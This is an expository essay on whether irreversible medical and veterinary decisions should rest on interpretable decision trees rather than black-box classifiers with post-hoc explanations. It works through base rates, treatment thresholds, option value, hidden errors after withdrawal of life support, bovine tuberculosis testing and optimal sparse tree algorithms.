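# Interpretable Tree Models and Black-Box Classifiers in Irreversible Medical and Biological Decisions

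## The argument and the terms it uses

Hospitals use computer programs to classify patients and scans, for example as diseased or healthy. Some actions that follow such classifications are irreversible, such as removing an organ, ending life support or slaughtering a herd. According to one argument, these decisions should rest on models that people can follow directly, especially small decision trees, rather than on models that nobody can follow and that a second program explains afterwards. Most of this argument comes from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which covers high-stakes decisions in general, including those made in courts and hospitals, and does not single out irreversible ones.

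Such a program can enter a decision by prompting doctors to examine a patient further. PANDA, built by Alibaba's research arm, is designed to find pancreatic lesions on CT scans, including scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Wang's *AI finding tumours that doctors might miss* describes Qiu Sijun, a 57-year-old retired bricklayer in eastern China who went to hospital for a routine diabetes check. Three days later, Zhu Kelei, the head of the pancreatic department, called him back because of a lead from PANDA. Qiu had early-stage pancreatic cancer, and Zhu removed the tumour. Xinhua's *AI in China spots cancers doctors might have missed* describes a similar patient, whose chest CT had appeared normal. PANDA marked a shadow on his pancreas, further tests confirmed a tumour, and surgeons removed it.

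Someone has to decide how far to trust the program's flag before surgeons operate, and a mistake in either direction is serious. *Diagnosis and Management of Pancreatic Cysts* reports that about 8–10% of the pancreatic cysts American surgeons remove turn out to be benign, and the operation can leave the patient with diabetes. The same review puts five-year survival for pancreatic cancer at 11%, so leaving a malignant growth in place is also dangerous.

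The program CompCyst sorts patients with pancreatic cysts into those who need surgery, monitoring or neither. Its developers trained it on 436 patients and tested it on a group of 426. *Artificial intelligence for the management of pancreatic diseases* reports that it classified 69% of the test group correctly, against 56% for standard care. *Pancreatic Cystic Neoplasms* reports that it would have spared more than half of the patients who had an unnecessary operation. Even with this improvement, a surgeon who always followed CompCyst would make the wrong choice for about three patients in ten and would not know which ones.

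### How often a flag is right

PANDA and CompCyst are classifiers, programs that assign a case to a class from measured features or an image. When the two classes are diseased and healthy, sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier labels diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels healthy. A false positive is a healthy case labeled diseased, and a false negative is a diseased case labeled healthy.

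Neither sensitivity nor specificity is the figure that a surgeon needs, which is the chance that a flagged patient has the disease. That chance also depends on prevalence, the share of diseased people among those the classifier examines. Take 10,000 people, a prevalence of 2%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. There are 200 diseased people, of whom the classifier flags 180. There are 9,800 healthy people, and it flags 5% of them, which is 490. So 670 people get a flag and 180 of them are diseased:

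$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27$$

Roughly 27% of the classifier's flags are right, even though most people would call it good on hearing its sensitivity and specificity. If doctors run it only on patients they already suspect, so that prevalence is 20%, the figure rises to 82%. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, can be misleading here. In the 2% population, this classifier is right 94.9% of the time, while a program that called everyone healthy would be right 98% of the time and miss every sick patient.

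PANDA's record shows the same effect at a much lower prevalence. Its developers, in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, report a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% for finding lesions in 20,530 consecutive patients. At the Ningbo hospital where Zhu works, PANDA has examined more than 180,000 scans since November 2024. It raised 1,400 alerts, of which about 300 needed follow-up and about two dozen led to a diagnosis of cancer, by the figures in The Decoder's *AI tool catches pancreatic cancer in routine scans before symptoms appear*. That is one cancer for every sixty alerts or so. (The other 1,100 alerts are not a clean count of false positives, since some of those patients may have had a real but harmless lesion.)

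A 27% chance of disease justifies an operation only if it is above the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating has a higher expected value than not treating. For most operations on the pancreas, 27% is presumably below the threshold, so the doctor has to find out whether this patient is one of the 180 with the disease or the 490 without it. The doctor can order further tests or, with some kinds of classifier, check whether the classifier's computation makes medical sense.

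### Trees, networks and black boxes

A decision tree classifies a case through a sequence of questions, where each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. A learning program usually picks the questions from data, but people have written such rules by hand for decades. The American College of Radiology's 2010 recommendation on removing pancreatic cysts amounts to a tree with one question, whether the cyst is larger than 3 cm. *Comparison of the diagnostic accuracy of three current guidelines* applied it to surgical patients, of whom 41 had cancer or the advanced cell changes that precede it and 228 had neither. The rule identified 54% of the patients with cancer or advanced changes, and only about 20% of the patients it would have sent to surgery had either. This tree is easy to follow but a poor guide, and the argument for trees requires them to be both easy to read and accurate.

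A neural network is a classifier made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known answers. PANDA is a deep network, meaning one with many layers. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical study of medical machine learning, Grote (2023) writes that such models are hard to follow because they have billions of adjustable values, a nonlinear structure and no explicit medical knowledge. A tree narrows a case down one question at a time, whereas a network processes all of its inputs at once. Sokol and Vogt (2023) use this contrast in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* to explain why trees are easier to follow.

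A black box is a model whose computation people cannot follow. Rudin points out that this can happen because the model is too complicated for anyone to grasp, as deep networks are, or because its owner keeps it secret. Her example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It takes more than 130 factors, but its documentation suggests to her that people could follow it well enough if the company published it. Researchers may not even be able to run test cases through a secret model, whereas with a complicated but public one they at least know which variables go in and can study the parts. Publication would do little to make a deep network understandable, and the dispute over medical classifiers is mostly about complexity.

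### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Rudin calls a model interpretable if it is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. For the medical argument, the relevant constraint is that a person can follow how the model reaches its output without a second model to explain it. Small trees, some regression formulas, and short scoring systems in which a doctor adds up a few points all meet this constraint.

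A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. The method leaves the black box unchanged and adds, for example, a list of the features that mattered most for a particular patient, or a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image credited with influencing the output.

The value of such an account depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model actually computes. An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin gives the example of a hypothetical model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model that used race could reproduce the first one's predictions fairly well. An explanation based on the second model would be that the first flagged a man because he is black, even though the first does not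 use race.

Rudin also argues more generally that every explanation of a black box must depart from the model somewhere, because an explanation that matched it completely would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is therefore wrong in a tenth of cases. This doesn't quite follow, because an explanation can leave out part of the model without getting it wrong. Sokol and Vogt mention counterfactual explanations, which name a small change to the input that would have switched the output (for instance, that with a slightly smaller cyst the program would have recommended monitoring). Such an explanation can be exactly true of the model while covering only one patient. But a doctor who reads a post-hoc explanation often cannot tell whether it is faithful, so a weaker form of Rudin's argument is still serious.

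Interpretability comes in degrees. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* proposes a strict test, which a model passes if a person can take the input and the model and step through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time. A tree with four questions passes, but a very deep tree may fail, and the article argues that it can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The limit on reasonable time is not fixed. For Sokol and Vogt, a tree is always transparent because all of it is visible, but it is interpretable only if it is small and the reader understands how trees work and what the features mean. They cite a study in which people who were asked to name the most important feature in a drawing of a tree tended to pick the one in the top question, which is not necessarily the most important.

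### The five premises

The argument, stated in these terms, has five premises. This version is a reconstruction. Rudin defends versions of premises 2 to 5, Grote and others have applied the case to medicine, and the emphasis on irreversibility in premise 1 goes beyond what Rudin wrote.

1. Where a decision is irreversible, people must catch errors before they act, because they cannot repair them afterwards.
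2. A small decision tree shows what the program computed for the case at hand.
3. Post-hoc explanations of a black box do not show this dependably.
4. The tree costs little or no accuracy.
5. People who can follow the computation catch errors that they would otherwise miss.

The conclusion is that irreversible decisions should be based on a small tree or another interpretable model rather than a black box with an explanation attached.

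Premise 2 is close to true by definition if "small" means small enough for the particular reader. Most of the dispute is about the other four premises, and all four can be challenged. On post-hoc explanations, Rudin herself makes a concession when she discusses a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word describes the equipment, not the patient, so it is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. She writes that an interpretable model would have exposed the shortcut, "or even an explainable model". Post-hoc explanations may therefore still catch some glaring errors, even if they are not dependable in general.

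Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful measurements such as age, blood values and cyst size, where she finds that simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well. In support, *Machine learning in pancreas surgery, what is new?* summarises an international study of 3,708 patients in which logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, predicted malignancy about as well as a combination of several machine-learning methods. The claim is weaker for images. PANDA works from raw scans, and Grote doubts that a tree or a regression formula could equal a state-of-the-art network that performs very well on a clinical task. For images, Rudin proposes specially built networks rather than trees. The case of Qiu Sijun is therefore a hard one for premise 4.

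Premise 5 is about people, and it matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* recounts the usual example, a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. The model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A doctor who saw this rule in a tree could object at once. Experiments are needed to establish whether doctors notice such rules in practice.

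Premises 4 and 5 can also make up for each other, because only the errors that remain after review reach the patient. In the earlier example of 9,800 healthy people, the black box produced 490 false positives. If doctors dismissed half of these on review, 245 would remain. A tree with a specificity of 94% would produce 588 false positives, but it would still do less harm if its readability let doctors dismiss more than 343 of them, or about 58%. If they dismissed only half, 294 would remain and the tree would be the worse choice. This calculation leaves out missed cancers and correct flags that doctors wrongly overrule, and either could change which model is better.

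The rival view, which Grote calls reliabilism, is that doctors may act on a model they do not understand once proper testing has shown that it is reliable and benefits patients, just as they prescribe drugs whose mechanism is unknown.

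## What makes a decision irreversible and why that matters

Premise 1, that people must catch errors before they act, applies to irreversible decisions. A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would cause about as much harm as the decision did. If a surgeon removes a patient's whole pancreas because of a growth, the patient will need insulin for life, even if a pathologist finds a week later that the growth was benign.

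Irreversibility is separate from high stakes, urgency and uncertainty, but they are easy to confuse because many medical decisions involve all four. Putting a patient on a ventilator is high-stakes, but doctors can take the patient off it the next day. Removing a harmless mole is irreversible, but the stakes are low. Suspected bacterial meningitis is urgent, so doctors start antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, and they can stop the drug if the results are negative. A doctor who is uncertain about a small pancreatic cyst can order another scan in six months and decide then. Amputating a gangrenous foot is permanent, even if the surgeon has no doubts about it.

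Rudin bases her argument on high stakes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, warns that in high-stakes decisions "even one false negative or one false positive could be too ...". This gives a doctor little guidance, because adjusting a classifier to avoid false positives usually produces more false negatives. Rudin's examples also differ in how much of the harm can be undone. During the Californian wildfires of 2018, a commercial model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. The company could correct the rating, but that could not help people who had already breathed the smoke. A parole board that wrongly refuses a prisoner can release him later, but it cannot give back the extra months. Most high-stakes decisions are partly irreversible, which raises the question of whether irreversibility adds anything to her argument.

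### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one, both compared with no treatment. Treating then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)H, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses this threshold in a rule for deciding whether to treat, test or do neither.

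Suppose B is 9 units. (All values in this worked example are illustrative.) If H is 1, the threshold is 0.10, and if H is 6, it is 0.40. A flag with a 27% chance of being right, like the one in the earlier example, would justify treatment if H were 1 but not if H were 6. H = 1 could represent the harm of a mistaken treatment that doctors stop once they discover the mistake, and H = 6 that of one they cannot undo.

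High stakes alone do not raise the threshold. If B and H both become ten times larger, the threshold and the right decision stay the same, but getting the decision right becomes more valuable and justifies more effort. This supports Rudin's claim that in high-stakes work, the harm from a flawed model outweighs the extra time needed to build an interpretable one. Unlike a proportional increase in B and H, an irreversible harm on one side can change which decision is right.

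So far, though, irreversibility only increases H, as any other serious harm would. It has a distinct effect when the doctor could learn more before deciding.

### Waiting for more information

Economists first worked out why irreversibility matters by studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much preserving it is worth. If people leave the land alone, they can learn more and still build later, but once they build, they cannot restore it. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. Henry (1974) called the resulting preference for the reversible option the irreversibility effect. It holds even without risk aversion, for someone who cares only about the average result.

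The same effect appears in medicine with the same numbers. Let p be 0.5 and H be 6. Operating now has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 6 = 1.5, and p is above the threshold of 0.40, so the threshold rule favours surgery. But suppose the doctor can wait for a perfect test, and disease progression during the delay reduces a sick patient's benefit from 9 units to 7. Healthy patients then avoid the operation, and waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. The threshold rule misses this better option because it only compares operating now with never operating.

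If H were 1, acting now would be worth 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.0, which is more than 3.5. In that case, the doctor should treat at once and stop if the test shows a mistake.

In general, if a delay harms a sick patient by c units, waiting for a perfect test is better than treating now as long as p is below H/(H + c). With c = 2, that limit is 0.75 when H is 6 and about 0.33 when H is 1. Pauker and Kassirer call this limit the test-treatment threshold. Above it, a doctor should treat without testing.

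The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Doctors can easily overlook the third. If no test is coming, delay only means that everyone has the operation later, which in the example is worth 0.5, less than operating at once. Treating the choice as all or nothing is also a simplification. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible, and surgeons often have intermediate options too, such as taking a biopsy or removing part of an organ.

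### What a check before acting is worth

The irreversibility effect is a reason to gather more information about the patient, but an interpretable model does not provide a new measurement. It gives the doctor a chance to notice that a recommendation rests on a bad reason and to reject it. The value of that chance depends on how often the doctor also rejects correct recommendations.

Take the patients for whom a classifier recommends surgery, and let p be the share of them who are sick. Suppose that the check leads doctors to reject a share d of the false positives and, by mistake, a share a of the true positives. The average value of the check per patient is

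$$(1-p)\,dH - p\,aB$$

The first term is the harm healthy patients avoid, and the second is the benefit sick patients lose. With p = 0.5, d = 0.5 and a = 0.1, the check is worth 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05 when H is 6. When H is 1, it is worth 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20, so doctors would do better to follow the classifier without checking. To be worthwhile, the check has to catch false positives at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it rejects true positives when H is 6, and at more than nine times that rate when H is 1. This difference is the clearest support that irreversibility gives to premise 1.

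In this formula, d and a must count only what interpretability adds to the checking clinicians already do. A surgeon who gets a flag from a black box still looks at the scan and the blood tests. If surgeons reject 40% of false positives with the black box and 50% with a tree, then d is 0.1. If the tree also makes them reject an extra 10% of the true positives, the gain of 1.05 becomes a loss of 0.15, even with H = 6. If it causes no extra wrong rejections, the gain is 0.30.

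The formula also assumes that a sick patient whom the doctor wrongly rejects never gets treated. If a doctor who doubts the classifier orders the perfect test instead, such a patient loses only 2 units from the delay. The check with d = 0.5 and a = 0.1 is then worth 1.40 when H is 6 and 0.15 when H is 1. Checking is therefore safer when a doctor who distrusts a flag can investigate further than when the only choices are to operate or send the patient home.

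### Acts that hide their own errors

Some irreversible acts also destroy the evidence that they were mistakes. After a cardiac arrest, many resuscitated patients remain in a coma, and doctors use reflexes, brain recordings and blood tests to predict whether they will recover. If the prognosis is poor, doctors and relatives may decide to end life support. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, explain why nobody can tell afterwards whether the prognosis was wrong. Suppose that a test predicts a poor outcome for 100 patients, ten of whom would have recovered. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, every patient dies and the test appears to have been right each time. Doctors can discover a mistaken good prognosis, because the patient stays on life support and does not recover.

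The hidden errors can also spread from one test to the next. Researchers judge a new test by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. Some of those patients died because an older test gave a false positive and doctors acted on it, so if the new test makes the same wrong prediction, it is counted as correct. Keeping doctors unaware of the new test's results does not solve this.

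When a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment, so that chance can only be estimated. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients who had died after withdrawal of life support, or from organ failure or a second arrest. The experts estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases at least one expert put it at 1% or more, and in 15.9% every expert who reviewed the case did. But the median estimate was below 1%, and at least one expert gave a chance of 10% or more in only 14.2% of cases. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

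Patients whom doctors kept on life support provide better evidence. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw support during the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome. One standard warning sign is that the pupils do not react to light and the eyes do not blink when touched. In the first week, five of the 29 tested patients who later did well had this sign, a false-positive rate of 17.2%. By day 14 the rate was 3%, or one patient in 33. None of the patients with two or more warning signs by day 14 had a good outcome.

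These results suggest that doctors make few hidden errors when they wait and combine several signs, and more when they rely on one sign early. The sample is small, and excluding patients whose doctors had withdrawn support early could have biased it. But Goetze and colleagues found that the excluded patients had signs at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients whose doctors continued support despite a poor prognosis. Timing is a greater concern than this possible bias, because doctors in the study by Elmer and colleagues who withdrew support for a poor neurological prognosis did so at a median of 76 hours after the arrest. The European guidelines of 2025, as summarised in *The neurological phoenix*,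 apply the irreversibility effect by advising doctors to wait at least 72 hours, require two signs that agree, and keep observing the patient if the picture is unclear.

A classifier trained on hospital records can learn the hidden errors too. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped. They die even sooner, and the model separates short from long survivors at least as well as before. Someone who monitored only this kind of accuracy would conclude that the model was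 working, but comparing how patients fared with and without it would reveal the harm.

A decision tree can have this problem too. If doctors had withdrawn support from patients with absent reflexes, a tree trained on their records would predict a poor outcome for such patients, and the same doctors would probably find that branch sensible. The tree would at least show which signs led to its prediction, so a researcher could ask whether those signs had also led doctors to withdraw support. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves the model with less to learn from. Because this remedy concerns the data, it can be used with both trees and black boxes.

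### Slaughter after a positive tuberculosis test

Bovine tuberculosis raises similar problems outside human medicine. The main test for live cattle in the British Isles compares the skin's reaction to proteins from the bovine and avian forms of the bacterium. *Test characteristics of the tuberculin skin test and post-mortem examination* describes the standard reading in 2015, under which an animal generally failed if the swelling from the bovine protein was more than 4 mm larger than the swelling from the avian one. This rule is a decision tree with one question. Animals that fail, known as reactors, are usually slaughtered.

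From January to March 2026, farmers in England paid for 112,335 tests on cattle that they wanted to move, and the tests found 25 reactors, according to the government's *Tuberculosis (TB) in Cattle* (2026). Even if all 25 were healthy, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.02%. But a farmer cannot tell from this rate whether a particular reactor is infected. The expected number of false positives would be about 22, nearly all of the reactors, if the test's specificity were 99.98%, but 11 if it were 99.99% and only one if it were 99.999%. A trial on a few thousand healthy cattle could not distinguish between these specificities. In *Towards Risk-Based Test Protocols*, van Dijk (2013) found that tiny changes in specificity had a similarly large effect when he modelled new outbreaks in average British herds. He also concluded that the more intensive testing that follows a confirmed outbreak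 very probably removes many healthy animals.

The authorities have reason to accept this, since an infected cow that stays in the herd can infect others. In the formula, B includes the rest of the herd, and a larger B lowers the threshold for slaughter. *Estimation of the Relative Sensitivity of the Comparative Tuberculin Skin Test* analyses 16 British outbreaks that ended with the slaughter of the entire herd as a last resort. The slaughtered cattle included 748 that had tested positive and 1,031 that had tested negative. Even on a stricter reading that flags more cattle, the test had detected only about 85% of the cattle found to be infected after slaughter.

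A carcass provides some feedback that a death after withdrawal of life support does not, but that feedback is inconclusive. In an Egyptian study, *Real-time PCR using atpE, conventional PCR targeting different regions of difference*, 36 of 2,200 cattle tested positive and were slaughtered, and 22 of them had no visible lesions. Those 22 may still have been infected, because infected animals don't always have lesions that an inspector can see.

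The skin test also shows that a readable rule helps people catch errors when they can recognise the cause. *Test performance data demonstrates utility of a cattle DIVA skin test reagent* reports no false positives in uninfected control cattle, but specificity fell to 30% in cattle that had received the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. A vet who knows that the rule depends on an immune reaction, and that the herd has been vaccinated, can see that a positive result is weak evidence of infection. In an unvaccinated herd, the same vet can follow the rule perfectly and still not know which of the animals that react are healthy.

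With cattle, irreversibility also depends on whose loss one counts. Death is irreversible for the cow, but a farmer who receives compensation can buy another, so the financial loss is largely reversible unless the animal belonged to a rare breeding line.

### Contesting a decision afterwards

When an automated decision is reversible, a right to challenge it can provide much of the protection that, under premise 1, comes from checking it beforehand. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. In some of the cases where it permits such decisions, it also gives people a right to contest the result. Someone who successfully contests the refusal of a loan can still get the loan, but a patient who successfully contests the removal of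 a healthy pancreas can get compensation and not the pancreas. If a patient died after doctors withdrew life support, relatives could bring a complaint, but there is probably no evidence that the patient would have recovered.

A challenge after the operation may still protect other patients by forcing the hospital to repair or abandon the classifier. The patient concerned benefits only from rights that apply before the operation, such as a second opinion or time to ask what the recommendation is based on. Article 22 may offer little help then, because a surgeon who reviews the output and makes the final choice has arguably taken a decision that is not "solely" automated. Rudin also points out that it is unclear whether an explanation given under such rules has to be faithful to the model.

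### When not acting is irreversible too

Doing nothing often closes off options, though Premise 1 seems to assume that it keeps them open. If doctors dismiss a correct flag for pancreatic cancer, the tumour may spread until surgery can no longer cure it. In the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, the harm also comes from withholding treatment. Similarly, in embryo selection, a clinic that discards a healthy embryo by mistake cannot recover it.

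This objection refutes any general preference for caution. In the worked example, waiting beat surgery because delay cost a sick patient only 2 units. If the tumour grew so fast that delay cost 7 of the 9 units, waiting for the perfect test would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, while operating at once would still be worth 1.5. The surgeon should then operate at once, even though the operation is irreversible and half of the patients are healthy. With p = 0.5 and H = 6, operating at once is better than waiting when delay costs a sick patient more than 6 units.

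When both acting and waiting can do permanent damage, doctors need better information in time to use it. A readable model helps here because a doctor can follow a short tree in minutes, while a biopsy or a second scan may take days or weeks. But reading the tree can also lead the doctor to reject a correct diagnosis, and with a fast-growing cancer that mistake is as permanent as an unnecessary operation. Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification: people should check an irreversible decision beforehand when the errors they are likely to catch would do more harm than the delay and the wrongly rejected flags.

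## How a decision tree reaches a diagnosis and when people can follow it

Premise 2 is that a small decision tree shows what the program computed for a particular case. The easiest way to test this is to build a tree from data and follow one patient through it. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that 100 patients had a pancreatic cyst removed, and that pathologists found cancer in 40 of them. Call those 40 patients sick and the rest healthy. A learning program has each patient's measurements from before the operation and looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the sick from the healthy. To compare questions, it needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is Gini impurity. If a share p of the group is sick, it equals

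$$1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p)$$

This is the chance that two patients drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different diagnoses. It is 0 when all patients have the same diagnosis and 0.5 when half of them are sick. For the full group of 100, it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The program tries splitting the patients by whether the main pancreatic duct is wider than 5 mm. Of the 50 patients with a wide duct, 35 are sick, which gives an impurity of 0.42. Of the 50 with a narrow duct, 5 are sick, which gives 0.18. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.30. The program repeats this calculation for every other question it could use, such as those about cyst size or a different duct cut-off, and keeps the question with the lowest weighted average.

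If the duct question wins, the program then repeats the search within each group. Among the patients with a wide duct, the best question turns out to be whether the cyst contains a solid lump. Among those with a narrow duct, no question helps enough, so the program stops there. The finished tree looks like this:

- Is the main duct wider than 5 mm?
  - No: healthy (5 of 50 patients were sick)
  - Yes: does the cyst contain a solid lump?
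    - Yes: sick (27 of 30 were sick)
    - No: healthy (8 of 20 were sick)

The three end points are the tree's leaves, and each leaf gives the diagnosis that most of the training patients who ended up there had.

A new patient has a 7 mm duct and no solid lump. Her duct is wider than 5 mm, so the next question is about the lump, and because she has none, the verdict is "healthy". A doctor can check both answers against the scan and see that the patient's age played no part. The doctor can also see that "healthy" is misleading, because 40% of the training patients in this leaf had cancer. The useful output of a leaf is its share of sick patients, which the doctor can compare with the treatment threshold. If the threshold is 0.10, as in the earlier example of a treatment that doctors can stop, this patient should be treated.

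### Greedy trees and optimal trees

CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993) are widely used programs that build trees in roughly this way, though C4.5 uses a different measure of impurity. Both are greedy, meaning they choose the best question at each step and never go back to test whether a worse first question would have led to a better tree. They then prune branches that contribute little.

Greedy building can miss patterns that involve two features at once. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two blood markers is raised, and 25 patients have each of the four possible combinations. Half of all patients are sick. If the program splits them by either marker alone, half of each group is still sick, so impurity does not fall. The greedy method therefore gives no reason to use either marker, although a tree that used both would classify every patient correctly.

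Greedy trees can also be larger than they need to be. Rudin warns that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows that on Monk 2, a standard test dataset, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves, while a program that searches for the best small tree produced one with nine. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) write in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that the user of a greedy program cannot tell how much better the tree could have been. A hospital that gets a large or inaccurate tree from CART may therefore wrongly conclude that no small, accurate tree exists.

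Optimal sparse trees are meant to solve this problem. The program searches for the tree with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

where λ is the price of a leaf. Take λ = 0.01. Without any questions, the tree for the 100 cyst patients has one leaf, which calls everyone healthy and is wrong 40 times, so it scores 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41. With the duct question alone, it is wrong about 15 healthy patients and 5 sick ones and has two leaves, so it scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. The question about the lump reduces the errors to 16 and adds a leaf, for a score of 0.19. Any further leaf would have to remove more than one error per 100 patients to lower the score again.

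Finding the best tree is hard because the number of possible trees grows rapidly with the number of features. The problem is NP-hard, so probably no method can solve every large case quickly. But programs can solve many practical cases by ruling out most of the possible trees without examining each one.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists. A rule list is a simple kind of tree in which each rule either gives a prediction or passes the case on to the next rule. One rule list in the paper predicts whether a defendant in Florida will face a new charge within two years. It predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no new charge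 for everyone else.

CORELS builds lists rule by rule and keeps track of the best complete list so far. Suppose this list scores 0.19, the penalty per rule (λ) is 0.01, and an unfinished list with three rules has already misclassified 17% of the cases. Adding rules cannot undo those errors, so every list that begins with those three rules will score at least 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20. CORELS can discard all of them without checking them individually. When no unfinished lists remain, it has proved that its best list is optimal.

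The price of a rule has a large effect on how long the proof takes. On 29,595 records of police searches in New York, with 46 possible conditions, Angelino and colleagues report these average times:

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | about 27 minutes |

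GOSDT, the program by Lin and colleagues, extends the approach to full decision trees. It searches separately for the best subtree for each group of patients that a sequence of questions can produce. If several sequences produce the same group, GOSDT solves that group only once. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on the best score for each group and tightens them until they meet. A user who stops it early learns how far the current tree could be from the best one.

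GOSDT can easily handle tens of thousands of cases but works best with a small or medium number of features. Continuous measurements are difficult for it because they allow many cut-offs. For example, 200 different cyst sizes allow 199 cut-offs. Some other programs save time by ignoring any cut-off between two neighbouring cases with the same diagnosis. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a way to speed up GOSDT using guesses from a more complex model. On a re-arrest dataset and a credit dataset, the faster version generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial competitor.

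A tree is "optimal" here only for the training data, the chosen features, the chosen penalty per leaf, and the way the program counts errors. Suppose that a blood test could divide the 50 patients with a narrow duct into 25 of whom 5 are sick and 25 of whom none are. Most patients in both groups are healthy, so the test would change neither the diagnoses nor the number of errors, and the program would leave it out. But with a treatment threshold of 0.10, the test is useful because it separates patients with a 20% risk from patients with almost none. GOSDT would include the test if the user gave missed cases a weight of nine, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. A hospital that wants a tree for treatment decisions therefore has to choose the threshold before it builds the tree.

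### A tree for chest pain

Emergency doctors must decide which patients with chest pain may be having a heart attack and need a bed in the coronary care unit. *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients* (1982) describes a flow chart with nine clinical factors that a program derived from data on 482 patients at one hospital. *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients* (Goldman, Cook and colleagues, 1988) presents a new version built from data on 1,379 patients at two hospitals.

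The first question in Medical Algorithms' *protocol for evaluating patients with chest pain in the emergency department* is whether two or more electrocardiogram leads show ST elevation or Q waves that are not known to be old. Both are signs of damage to the heart muscle. If the answer is yes, the patient goes straight to a leaf where 75% of patients had a heart attack. If not, later questions include whether pressing on the chest reproduces the pain, whether the pain is stabbing, and whether it spreads to the back, abdomen or legs. Skyscape, a medical reference publisher, lists heart attack rates from 1% to 75% for the tree's 14 leaves.

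Goldman and colleagues tested the tree, which fits on one page, on 4,770 new patients at six hospitals. It identified 88% of the patients with heart attacks, about the same share as the doctors who were deciding on admission. Its specificity, the share of patients without heart attacks that it classified correctly, was 74%, compared with 71% for the doctors.

The cut-off for admission in the Medical Algorithms version is a probability of 7%. By the threshold formula, this means that the benefit of treating a patient with a heart attack is about 13 times the harm of an unnecessary admission. A low cut-off makes sense because doctors can discharge a healthy patient the next day, but a patient they wrongly send home may die.

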